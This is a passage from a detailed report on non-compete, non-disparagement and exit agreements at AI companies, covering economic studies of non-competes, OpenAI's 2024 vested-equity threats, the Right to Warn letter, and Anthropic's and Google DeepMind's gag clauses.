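The rise of 1.64 points among Hawaii's technology workers overstates the effect of the ban, because technology workers elsewhere also began to leave more often. Subtracting their rise of 0.50 points leaves 1.14, which is 12.5 per cent of the original rate of 9.1 per cent. Some other change in Hawaii, such as a tourist boom that created jobs of every kind, might also have led more people to leave. The rate among other workers rose 0.16 points more in Hawaii than elsewhere. Subtracting that as well leaves 0.98 points, or about 11 per cent of the original rate. Out of every 1,000 technology workers, about 101 would leave each quarter instead of 91.

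The method assumes that, without the ban, Hawaii's technology workers would have followed the same path as the comparison groups. It would give the wrong answer if, for example, a large software company had closed in Honolulu that summer. Balasubramanian and colleagues pretended that other states or industries had passed the ban, checked how often they found an effect this large, and concluded that chance was an unlikely explanation. Still, the estimate depends on the comparison group. Compared only with other industries in Hawaii, the increase was just 0.27 points, which could easily be chance.

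Hawaii is also an unusual labour market, because a worker there cannot drive to a job in another state. The law banned both non-competes and clauses against approaching former clients, so some of the effect may come from banning the latter. The departure rate counts everyone who left, including people who were dismissed or went into another line of work. The effect shrank from 1.12 points in the first year to 0.68 in later quarters, perhaps because the first months included people who had been waiting for a chance to move.

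### Effects on pay

The same study found that the ban raised monthly pay for newly hired technology workers in Hawaii by 4.2 per cent, but average pay for all technology workers there by only 0.7 per cent. A gap makes sense because the ban did not cancel existing clauses and most people renegotiate their pay only occasionally. The increase for new hires faded from about 5.5 per cent in the first year to 1.7 per cent afterwards.

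Balasubramanian and colleagues also followed technology workers in 30 states between 1991 and 2008. Eight years after starting a job, workers in a state with average enforcement of non-competes had held 8 per cent fewer jobs and earned 4.6 per cent less in total than similar workers in a state that didn't enforce them. This part of the study compares states instead of tracking a change in the law, so its results are more likely to reflect other differences between states such as California and Florida.

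Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz studied the whole American workforce. They scored every state's rules for each year from 1991 to 2014, using legal scholars' criteria, such as whether a court will enforce a non-compete against someone who was fired and whether it will narrow a clause that is too broad. More than 90 per cent of the changes came from court rulings, which are less likely than new legislation to respond to the local economy. A change from fairly lenient rules, at the 25th percentile, to fairly strict ones, at the 75th, lowered average earnings by about 2 per cent, or $3,000 a year for someone earning $150,000.

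Johnson and colleagues also estimate that making non-competes unenforceable everywhere would raise average earnings by 3.5 to 13.7 per cent. This estimate is much less certain than the 2 per cent figure because it extrapolates well beyond the legal changes they observed.

Their most surprising result is that when one state made non-competes easier to enforce, earnings and job moves also fell in counties just across the state border, where the law had not changed. This is probably because employers advertise fewer vacancies when fewer people leave, so even workers who never signed a non-compete receive fewer offers. A contract that pays a researcher well for a long restriction may suit both her and her employer, but it can still reduce pay and job offers for researchers elsewhere.

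Workers normally use a labour shortage to get raises. Johnson and colleagues found that where non-competes are hard to enforce, a worker's pay reflects the best job market since she was hired, but where they are easy to enforce, it depends more on the job market when she started. AI researchers have been in very short supply, so a non-compete could cost them more in lost raises than it costs people in fields where workers are less scarce.

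Studies of well-paid groups conflict on whether non-competes lower pay. One study of executives, based on three changes in state law, found that stricter enforcement lowered their pay, while another, based on a larger set of changes, found that it raised their pay. Physicians earn more in states with stricter enforcement. Research on managers found that those with non-competes start on higher pay but receive smaller raises. Highly paid people may be better able to demand something in return for signing.

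### Effects on innovation

*Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) used the same scores of state law and found strong evidence against non-competes in patent data. The average increase in enforceability led to 16 to 18 per cent fewer patents, weighted by how often later inventors cited them. This is a large effect, given that the increase usually came from a single court ruling. It grew over time and lasted at least ten years.

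Johnson and colleagues tested whether patenting fell only because companies kept more inventions secret, which they may do if non-competes keep ideas from leaking. Patenting also declined for drugs and medical devices, which companies almost always patent because competitors can copy them by taking a product apart. The study found no detectable change in how often companies reported having valuable trade secrets. The number of the most cited patents fell at least as much as the number of ordinary ones, so the loss was not confined to trivial inventions.

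The study also partly supports the employers' argument. Companies spent more on research and development when they could enforce non-competes, as one would expect if they worried less about losing the results. But they produced fewer patents, inventors moved less, and fewer new companies started. The decline in patents was twice as large for those that cited another American company's work as for those that did not. These findings fit Ronald Gilson's argument about Silicon Valley.

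*Innovation through Inventor Mobility* (Reinmuth and Rockall, 2023) also found that stricter enforcement reduced innovation, with the largest effect on the most novel patents. The paper used a different source to identify changes in state law, so the result is less likely to depend on how one team scored those changes.

To check whether inventors had taken their ideas to other states, Johnson and colleagues compared types of technology instead of states. Patenting fell nationally in technologies concentrated in states that had made non-competes easier to enforce, so the activity had not simply moved elsewhere. The researchers estimate that an average-sized increase in enforceability in every state at once would reduce patenting by 23 per cent.

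Non-compete bans that leave out skilled workers may do little to help new companies. The Economic Innovation Group (2023) reports that the number of technology establishments rose by 10.2 per cent after Hawaii's ban. Oregon's reform, which freed low-wage workers from non-competes, produced no statistically significant increase. The comparison supports the concern that a British ban limited to workers below a salary threshold would do little for innovation, but the evidence is weak because it comes from two states with very different economies.

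### Clauses that deter people without being enforceable

The studies of state law measure what happens when courts become more or less willing to enforce non-competes, so they would miss any effect the clauses have where no court would enforce them. Starr, Prescott and Bishara looked for such an effect in their survey. Workers with non-competes were less likely to move to competitors even in states that did not enforce them, and they often gave the clause as a reason for turning an offer down. Those who thought a lawsuit likely were more likely to refuse. But employees who sign non-competes may differ in other ways from those who don't, so the survey could not establish that the clauses kept them from moving.

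In *Clause and Effect* (2026), Cowgill and colleagues removed that problem by randomly assigning non-competes. They worked with two competing finance firms and made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters. The first firm hired recruiters to screen CVs for up to an hour, which gave them access to confidential information about candidates and pay. All the contracts contained an NDA. Some had no non-compete, some had one on page seven, and some displayed it prominently and required an extra signature. The second firm then offered the recruiters work and gave them a chance to reveal the first firm's secrets. The researchers made sure neither firm would enforce the terms.

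Half of the people who opened a contract with a non-compete on page seven spent 2.6 seconds or less on that page. People with that contract accepted the job as often as people who had no non-compete. When the non-compete was prominent, 15 per cent fewer accepted, about the same effect as cutting the wage by $12 an hour.

The non-compete had no detectable effect on moves to the second firm until the first firm sent departing workers a reminder of their obligations. After that, moves fell by 52 per cent among people with the clause on page seven and by 36 per cent among those who had been shown it prominently. The clauses deterred people even in states that would not enforce them. The prominent clause may have had a smaller effect because people who planned to ignore it had less reason to refuse the job, and so may have made up more of those who accepted.

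Workers whose offers had no non-compete earned 12 to 17 per cent more in total from the two firms, and the researchers could rule out even a small increase in leaked secrets. This is direct evidence that an NDA can protect secrets without a ban on joining a rival. But a recruiter who spends an hour reading CVs can easily recognise which facts are confidential and choose not to pass them on. The experiment did not test work such as AI research, where secrets are hard to separate from skill.

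Company lawyers often send a departing AI researcher a reminder of her duties. The experiment suggests that the reminder could change her decision even if she had forgotten the clause and no court would uphold it. The effect could be much larger or smaller for her, because she may give up a year of her career by obeying, while a freelance recruiter gives up a few hours' work.

### Evidence that non-competes encourage training and investment

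Employers may train staff less if competitors can easily hire them away. In *Consider This* (2019), Starr compared occupations that use non-competes heavily with those that rarely do, in states with different laws. Going from no enforcement of non-competes to an average level was associated with a 14 per cent increase in training. Employers paid for most of it, and it tended to teach new skills or improve existing ones. Hourly wages were about 4 per cent lower, although they should have risen if training made workers more productive and workers shared in the gain. The study compares states at one point in time, so it can't rule out that stricter states differ in other ways that affect training.

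Jessica Jeffers, a finance professor, found a similar trade-off for investment. She used LinkedIn profiles to follow employees and compared states before and after they changed their rules. When non-competes became easier to enforce, fewer employees left their companies, particularly in jobs that depend on specialised knowledge. Established companies that relied on these employees invested more, but fewer new companies entered the same industries.

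Jeffers found that companies bought more physical assets, such as equipment, and did not change their spending on intangible ones, such as research. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei found the reverse, and they attribute the difference to slightly different methods. Both results suggest that non-competes encourage some kind of investment, but the disagreement makes it hard to predict which kind an AI company would increase.

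Other findings also favour non-competes in part. One study of legal changes in Texas and Florida concluded that companies pursued riskier research projects when they could keep their staff. But research on medical devices found that stricter rules encouraged inventions that build on earlier ones and discouraged those that break with them. Monahova and Foreman (2023), economic consultants who reviewed the evidence while the FTC was preparing its rule, argued that the evidence did not unequivocally support a near-total ban. The patent studies and the field experiment have since weakened their position, but the evidence on training and investment still stands.

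The patent results suggest that, for society, the extra investment usually does not make up for the lost movement of people and ideas, because companies that spent more on research still patented less.

### How far the results apply to AI companies

AI researchers are more like the specialists in Michigan than the average American worker. Someone who trains frontier models has few potential employers that don't compete with her current one, so a non-compete should restrict her more than it restricts a programmer who could move to a bank or a hospital. The effect on job moves also seems to extend to high earners. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that their results from the 30 states held up when they looked at people in the top 2 per cent of starting pay instead of technology workers.

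Effects of this size would be hard to see in the figures that AI companies' critics and defenders usually quote. Google DeepMind kept 78 per cent of its staff over two years, so about 12 per cent left each year. If its non-competes reduced departures by a fifth, as in Michigan, it would have kept about 73 per cent without them. The gap in retention between DeepMind and OpenAI is larger than those five points and could have many other causes.

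The findings on pay are less likely to carry over to AI researchers. In a model by Cowgill and colleagues, a worker who knows about the clause and how likely the company is to enforce it demands higher pay for signing, and is no worse off than if she had turned the job down. Ordinary workers are far less informed than that, judging by the 2.6 seconds spent on page seven. A researcher with several offers and a good lawyer comes much closer to the worker in the model. A junior engineer at the same company may not, and the effects on other people's job offers remain even if every researcher negotiates well.

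Most of the American evidence also concerns restrictions that leave people without pay from their old employer. Some DeepMind researchers are paid while they wait, as are people on garden leave. This pay replaces much of their lost income, but not a higher salary or valuable shares at the new company. It also doesn't speed the movement of ideas, which the patent studies suggest matters for innovation. None of the studies isolates the effect of paying people to stay at home.

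Patents are a poor guide to progress at AI companies, which keep many of their most valuable methods secret and publish others as papers. A 16 per cent fall in patents across a whole state is therefore weak evidence of how many discoveries a laboratory in London would lose. The investment findings may not apply well either. Several of the frontier companies that spend the most on data centres are based in California, where they cannot use non-competes, so fear of losing staff has evidently not stopped them from investing heavily.

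These studies measured job moves, wages, patents, new companies and leaked secrets. None measured safety or recorded whether employees objected to a dangerous product, reported wrongdoing or tested their work more carefully. *Labor Non-Compete Agreements* (Balan, 2021) includes the difficulty of escaping abusive employers among the harms that conventional economic research leaves out. Similarly, a researcher who stays at a company she considers reckless because she can't afford to leave would appear in the data only as someone who had not changed jobs.

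The direction of any effect on safety is also uncertain. A fall in job moves of 11 or 20 per cent could help safety teams by keeping them together, or it could leave worried staff stuck with managers who ignore them.

From June 2027, economists could study the effects of Washington state's ban by comparing AI staff there with similar staff in states that still enforce non-competes. Besides job moves, they could count internal safety objections, delays to releases and reports to regulators, if companies agreed to share the records. Small samples would be a serious obstacle. Even a simple comparison would need about 14,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as Hawaii's in a single quarter. Researchers might reach that number for all technical staff by combining several companies and years. But a safety team of 50 would lose only about one extra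 person every six months, too few to distinguish from chance.

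## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

OpenAI restricted what former employees could say more directly than a non-compete does. Until May 2024, it asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret, and warned them that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) revealed the practice on 17 May in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, which described an exit agreement she had seen. Five days later her employer, the news site Vox, published the contracts.

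### What departing staff had to sign

OpenAI was worth about $80 billion at the time but was privately owned, so its staff could not sell their equity on a stock exchange. Many received most of their expected pay as units in a holding company, which work much like shares. They assumed that vested units were theirs, like salary already paid. But Vox published a letter in which OpenAI told departing employees, "you are required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep their vested units.

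A release of claims is a promise not to sue the employer over anything that happened during the job. Employers often offer severance pay in exchange for one. OpenAI added a non-disparagement clause to its release and offered nothing in return except the units the employee had already earned.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the main clauses. Departing employees promised not to make disparaging statements to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", with no end date. They also had to keep the terms secret "now and forever", so they could not explain their silence. If they broke these promises, they would be liable for all the damage OpenAI suffered, without limit.

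The letter allowed 60 days, but OpenAI gave some people much less time. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to read them, and an OpenAI representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was warned that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". A week is a short time to find an employment lawyer and get advice on a long contract, especially for someone who has just left her job.

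The holding company's incorporation documents also allowed OpenAI to reduce to zero the vested units of anyone it dismissed, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company". They let OpenAI decide who could take part in tender offers, the occasional events at which a private company lets current and former staff sell their shares.

OpenAI threatened to use the second power against at least one person, who had refused to sign the first agreement and hired a lawyer. The company then stopped telling him that it could cancel his units and instead said it would shut him out of future sales unless he signed. According to Vox, most people had given in before that point.

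Exclusion from sales could cost a former employee nearly as much as cancellation of her units. She couldn't turn the units into cash, and their value might fall before she got another chance to sell. She might have to wait until OpenAI listed its shares on a stock exchange, which it had not done by the end of July 2026. Someone excluded in the spring of 2024 would by then have waited more than two years.

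Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". One former employee who had signed the agreement later received legal advice that the whole document would probably fail in court. California forbids employers to make workers give up legal claims to receive wages they are already owed, although it is less clear that units in a holding company count as wages.

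### Daniel Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on AI governance. He resigned in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is generally as capable as people. He had three unattractive options.

| Choice | Vested units | Freedom to criticise OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and stay quiet | Kept, and saleable when OpenAI allowed it | None |
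| Sign and criticise OpenAI anyway | At risk, with unlimited liability for damages as well | Only by breaking the agreement |
| Refuse to sign | At risk of cancellation or exclusion from sales | Kept, except for confidential information |

Kokotajlo refused to sign because he wanted to remain able to criticise the company in future, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say. He explained this in comments under a post by the LessWrong user simeon_c, who wanted to raise money to compensate him. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined, but he took on no new obligations when he left.

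Kokotajlo estimated that the equity would have made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Time puts its value at about $2 million. If both figures are right, refusing to sign left the family with roughly $350,000. Few people would accept such a loss to stay free to make criticisms they had not yet decided to make, and Kokotajlo wrote that he didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it.

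He seems to have kept the units in the end. A later comment in the same discussion credits Piper's reporting with pushing OpenAI to give them back. OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's units. Both accounts could be true, because he left in April 2024 and the 60 days had probably not run out when OpenAI abandoned the policy in late May.

### Why the threat could work without being carried out

OpenAI's main defence was that it had never taken back vested equity. But a company doesn't need to carry out a threat if people give in to it. If 99 out of 100 departing employees sign the agreement, the company's record depends only on how it treats the one who refused, and the other 99 have still lost their freedom to criticise it.

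As in Ines's case, even a small chance of a large loss could be enough to make someone sign. A departing employee with $2 million in vested units who would pay $100,000 to remain free to criticise the company will sign if she puts the chance of losing the units above 5 per cent. After reading a letter from the company's executives that made keeping her units conditional on signing, she could easily think the chance was higher.

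She also could not easily find out that OpenAI had never carried out the threat. People who had signed could not discuss the agreement, so they could not tell her what had happened to colleagues who had not signed. The secrecy clause therefore hid the threat from the public and also made it more believable.

One former employee who signed and now works at METR, which tests AI models, wrote in reply to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that they had probably never thought about losing their equity. They had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. Signing still had some effect, because a researcher who wants AI companies to share confidential information needs a reputation for keeping agreements, and that motive would have remained even if a court had ruled the clause void.

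### The apology and the signed documents

OpenAI first responded to Piper's report by saying that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

On 18 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, apologised for it and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message that leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

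Documents that Vox published on 22 May made it harder to believe that the leadership had not known. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the head of personnel, had signed the letter with the 60-day demand. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement that offered employees their own vested units in return for silence. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents on 10 April 2023, including the passages that let OpenAI cancel units and decide who could sell them.

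These signatures do not prove that Altman had read or remembered the passages, since chief executives sign many long documents prepared by lawyers. But four senior people had signed parts of the arrangement, and OpenAI's representatives were quoting it in emails to employees who asked for more time. At least one of those emails dates from the spring of 2024, so the company may still have been sending such warnings after Kwon's team noticed the problem. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the documents without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologized but did not explain.

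### Whom OpenAI released

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, as CNBC (2024) reported. OpenAI also announced that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI released a majority of its past employees.

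Piper later wrote that the people with mutual clauses included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and probably the leaders who had left to found Anthropic. A mutual clause is closer to an ordinary bargain, because each side gives something up and the employee is usually senior enough to negotiate. But senior people know the most about how a company's leaders make decisions on safety, so even if the exception covered only a few people, it may have kept some of the best-informed critics quiet.

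At first it was hard to tell how widely OpenAI had kept its promise. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* counted more than 500 former employees who might have signed such agreements, and only five of them had publicly reported being released. The total is a rough upper estimate, because some former staff never received the agreement or refused it. Piper replied that about half a dozen people she had spoken to before the memo had all since been released. Apart from people with mutual clauses, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and had not received the email. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get the email, but could get a release by writing to the company.

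Some people kept quiet about their release because of a flaw in OpenAI's wording. A former employee who had worked there in 2017 received an email that lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, so announcing the release would have revealed that the agreement existed. This person asked for permission to mention it, and OpenAI agreed. In other emails, OpenAI said that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Such a statement offers less protection than a release because a company can change its intentions.

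The May promises also left some doubt about who could sell their units. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. This expectation did not remove the company's power to exclude people from sales. Vox called on OpenAI to promise not to exclude anyone for refusing to sign or for criticising the company.

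### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, with the support of the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. All four current employees signed anonymously, while five of the seven former employees, including Kokotajlo, gave their names. This suggests that current staff feared more than the loss of vested equity.

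The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. They should provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They should let current and former staff raise concerns with the public as well, provided that trade secrets are protected.
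4. They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first request went further than OpenAI's memo, because a company can hinder a vested benefit by blocking its sale as well as by cancelling it. The fourth was the hardest for companies to accept, because an employee would have to judge whether the other processes had failed, and she might publish something that helped a competitor or a criminal. The signatories tried to meet this objection by accepting that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should use an anonymous process first, once an adequate one exists. Until then, they argued, staff should remain free to go to the public.

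In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders separates trade secrets from other confidential information. He defines trade secrets as information that another organisation could use to copy a system and take away the company's advantage. Internal discussions are also confidential, but they usually wouldn't help anyone build a model. The distinction doesn't help much when a test result reveals both a danger and a valuable new ability.

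### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Whistleblowers also complained about OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets. In a letter of 1 July 2024, they urged its chair, Gary Gensler, to enforce the rules against NDAs that discourage employees or investors from raising concerns with regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The letter was sent on behalf of "one or more" anonymous people and referred to a formal complaint they had already filed.

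An SEC rule forbids companies from obstructing anyone who wants to report a possible violation of securities law. The whistleblowers therefore had to show only that OpenAI's contracts could keep people from talking to the regulator, not that the company had released a dangerous model. *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the law firm KKC, presented the contracts as an obstacle to reporting concerns about AI safety. But the SEC's job is to protect investors, and it could fine a company for the wording of a contract without considering whether the company's safety tests were adequate.

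Senator Charles Grassley (2024), a Republican who has campaigned against restrictive NDAs for more than a decade, wrote to Altman about the complaint on 1 August. He was concerned that the agreements "may be stifling your employees from making protected disclosures" to government regulators.

It is unclear whether the SEC acted on the complaint. The agency generally keeps its investigations confidential, so it could have made enquiries and closed the matter without telling the public. OpenAI announced in May that it would drop the non-disparagement clause, so that decision cannot have been a response to the whistleblowers' July letter.

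### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees and presents itself as especially concerned with safety, had also asked some departing staff not to criticise it. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this on LessWrong in the summer of 2024, after another user raised the matter. Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing these terms since 1 June and had never made anyone's vested equity depend on them.

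Neel Nanda, a safety researcher who later signed the Right to Warn letter, left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months and received a cash payment as part of his exit agreement. He had no equity for the company to threaten. Looking back, he thought he had undervalued his ability to speak freely and had not seriously considered declining the money.

McCandlish at first described some of the agreements as "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Former employees objected that their agreements had clearly forbidden it. McCandlish then said that everyone was now free to disclose having signed a non-disparagement agreement, even if an NDA had prevented it before.

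Anthropic's first concession on criticism was narrower than OpenAI's. It promised not to enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns, but the clauses still applied to other subjects. Nanda asked for a full release and got one, but he could not guarantee that the company would do the same for everyone. Anthropic also promised to honour its own obligations under mutual agreements.

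OpenAI's agreement had all four features of a predatory term: the company presented it when people were leaving, paid nothing for it, tied it to pay they had already earned, and made it last for life. Nanda's agreement also came late and was secret, but Anthropic gave him something new in return, and he could have refused without losing anything he already had. That difference matters a lot to the employee but much less to the public, which in both cases heard nothing and could not have known that a contract was the reason.

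### The companies' terms in 2026

Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI and Anthropic still keep the promises they made in 2024, because a company can change its exit papers and tell only the people who are leaving. The conduct of employees who left recently gives some indirect evidence.

Andrew Ho left OpenAI on 29 July 2026 after eight months as a researcher. The next morning he advised his former colleagues on X to sell their shares if they could, because he thought AI companies were overvalued. He held about $700,000 of vested equity, according to *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026). Under the terms that Vox published, such a post could have put all of it at risk. His willingness to post suggests that OpenAI no longer routinely silences departing employees, although he was criticising its valuation rather than its safety.

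Ho still has a financial stake in OpenAI because he cannot sell his shares until the company has listed on the stock market and a lockup has ended, a period after listing when staff and other early shareholders may not sell. He told Roytburg that the shares were a "huge proportion" of his net worth. A safety scandal that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost him $70,000, so a former employee in his position has a reason to hold back damaging information even if no contract forbids criticism.

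NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 have also criticised it openly. OpenAI's 2023 incorporation documents allowed it to cancel the vested units of anyone it dismissed. The company promised in May 2024 never to take away vested equity, which should rule that out, but it is unclear whether it has removed the power from its documents.

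Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 9 September that Jacob Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic. Coxon told Axios that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His loss would conflict with McCandlish's account of Anthropic's practice only if the shares had already vested and he forfeited them for refusing to stay quiet.

### What former staff disclosed about safety

The best-known critics of OpenAI in 2024 spoke out without waiting for the memo. Jan Leike, who had jointly led the team working on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, wrote on 17 May that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". This was six days before OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement terms. Kokotajlo had never signed the exit agreement. In June he accused the company of "recklessly racing" to be the first to build AGI (The New York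 Times, quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*). In August he disclosed that nearly half of the staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of AI had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, is the clearest example of someone who became more outspoken after his release. The agreement bound him until that spring, and in June he signed the Right to Warn letter under his own name. He also discussed the agreement in public. Much of what released employees disclosed in the first weeks was about the contracts and how OpenAI had released people from them. They said little about unsafe models or skipped tests.

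Their NDAs may explain part of this. The former employee at METR considered confidentiality agreements one of the biggest obstacles to criticism, because they cover anything a person observed inside the company. A non-disparagement clause adds a further restriction only when the criticism rests on public information. Informal pressure mattered too, since an AI company can become less willing to collaborate with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. Many researchers also prefer to be seen as neutral experts.

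This account suggests that ending the non-disparagement clauses freed people to give opinions more than to reveal facts. Those opinions can still be valuable because a former employee may know which of a company's public claims deserve doubt. They matter most when the person's job is to judge AI companies. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed former staff who had taken senior posts at the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, and argued that nobody could trust their assessments of OpenAI while a secret contract might forbid them to criticise it.

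Hilton thought this went too far. He pointed out that officials in such posts already avoid publicly attacking individual companies, and that several of the posts require them to give up their shares. He also doubted that most of them had felt constrained in their official work, and some may not have noticed the clause when they signed. Other forum users replied that if an official says nothing critical about OpenAI, the public cannot tell whether she has no criticism or has promised not to voice it.

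No one knows how many of the several hundred former employees kept a safety concern to themselves because of the clause. Researchers could ask them in an anonymous survey, now that most are free to answer, but could not collect details of what they saw at OpenAI, because their confidentiality agreements still cover those.

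## Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism

Some of Google DeepMind's British staff have signed contracts that forbid them to criticise Google, even after they leave, The Washington Post reported on 3 November 2026. Its reporters had reviewed one contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Google has not disclosed how many people the ban covers.

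OpenAI presented its non-disparagement clause to departing employees, whereas DeepMind's staff agreed to theirs when they joined. DeepMind's clause is therefore less predatory by most tests. A recruit can read it before accepting the job and receives a salary in return, and there are no reports that Google has threatened anyone's vested equity. But a lifetime ban is hard to justify by Google's interests, since a researcher's opinion of the company in 2060 could hardly harm it. Many staff also seem to have overlooked or forgotten the clause until a colleague pointed it out.

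### Sofia Liguori's resignation

That colleague was Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who joined DeepMind in May 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. She objected to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to Israel. In April 2026 Google also agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts Liguori, who objected to what Google was already doing, with other AI researchers who had resigned because they feared that AI might turn against humanity.

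Liguori first tried to change the company from inside. In August 2025 she wrote to her team asking to discuss Nimbus at a meeting, but a senior manager refused, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). She then posted news articles about the project in internal channels. She says that posts containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking a rule against aggressive language. More than 600 employees, including Liguori, signed a petition against the Pentagon deal. DeepMind staff also sought to unionise to end military use of Google's AI, and 98 per cent of the Communication Workers Union members who voted backed the bid, Fortune reported.

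International Business Times UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* reports that Liguori, while still employed, told Bloomberg that the company answered staff concerns by encouraging people to trust its leaders, "but it's all left very broad". She stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October. She had been prepared for dismissal, but told Breese that "being sued by Google is different". She decided to ignore the clause anyway and gave interviews to the BBC and others.

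A second DeepMind researcher resigned over military work in October, and the two departures led British colleagues to check their own contracts, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026) reports that dozens of them joined an internal discussion of the clause, and that some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. Those who joined were a small part of DeepMind's London workforce, but their number is a poor measure of how many object, because joining in meant criticising Google where managers might see it.

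### Google's assurance and why staff want more

In response, a Google executive told British staff that the company does not enforce the ban against people who have left. A spokesperson said that Google had recently removed the post-employment part of the ban from new recruits' contracts. Google also pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns about safety and responsibility, and the spokesperson told the Post, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

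These changes leave people in different positions, depending on when they signed.

| Person | Ban on criticism during the job | Ban on criticism after the job |
|---|---|---|
| New recruit | Apparently still applies | Removed |
| Current employee with an old contract | Applies | Still in the contract, but Google says it does not enforce it |
| Former employee with an old contract | Ended with the job | Still in the contract, but Google says it does not enforce it |

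Staff want Google to delete the clause from the old contracts too. Google keeps the right to sue despite its assurance, as OpenAI did when it told some former employees in 2024 that it did "not intend to enforce" their agreements.

English law gives such an assurance some force. Under a doctrine called promissory estoppel, a judge can stop a company from breaking a clear promise not to use a legal right, if someone has relied on the promise and it would be unfair to let the company break it. Suppose Ines has the old DeepMind contract, leaves in January and criticises Google in February, relying on the assurance. In June Google announces that it will enforce the clause. A judge would probably not let Google sue her over what she said in February. But a company can usually withdraw such a promise by giving reasonable notice, so she might have to stay silent from then on.

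Ines would also have to prove what the executive said. "We do not enforce this" could be a promise about the future or a description of the past, and the doctrine requires a clear promise. A spoken assurance also might not change the contract, because many contracts require changes to be in writing, and the Supreme Court upheld such a term in *MWB v Rock Advertising* (2018). Google could remove the doubt with a deed, a formal document that binds the company even if it gets nothing in return. One deed could release everyone who had signed the old terms.

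The assurance is probably worth more in practice than its legal weight suggests. If Google sued a former researcher over a safety warning after telling staff it would not, the lawsuit could attract far more attention than the warning had. But a publisher's lawyer deciding whether to print Ines's book will read her contract, and someone who left DeepMind in 2022 may never have heard what the executive told staff in 2026. The assurance also doesn't help current employees who want to speak.

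Google might want to keep the clause for an extreme case, such as a former executive who campaigns against the company for a competitor. One employee gave the Post a less generous explanation: "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

### What British law protects

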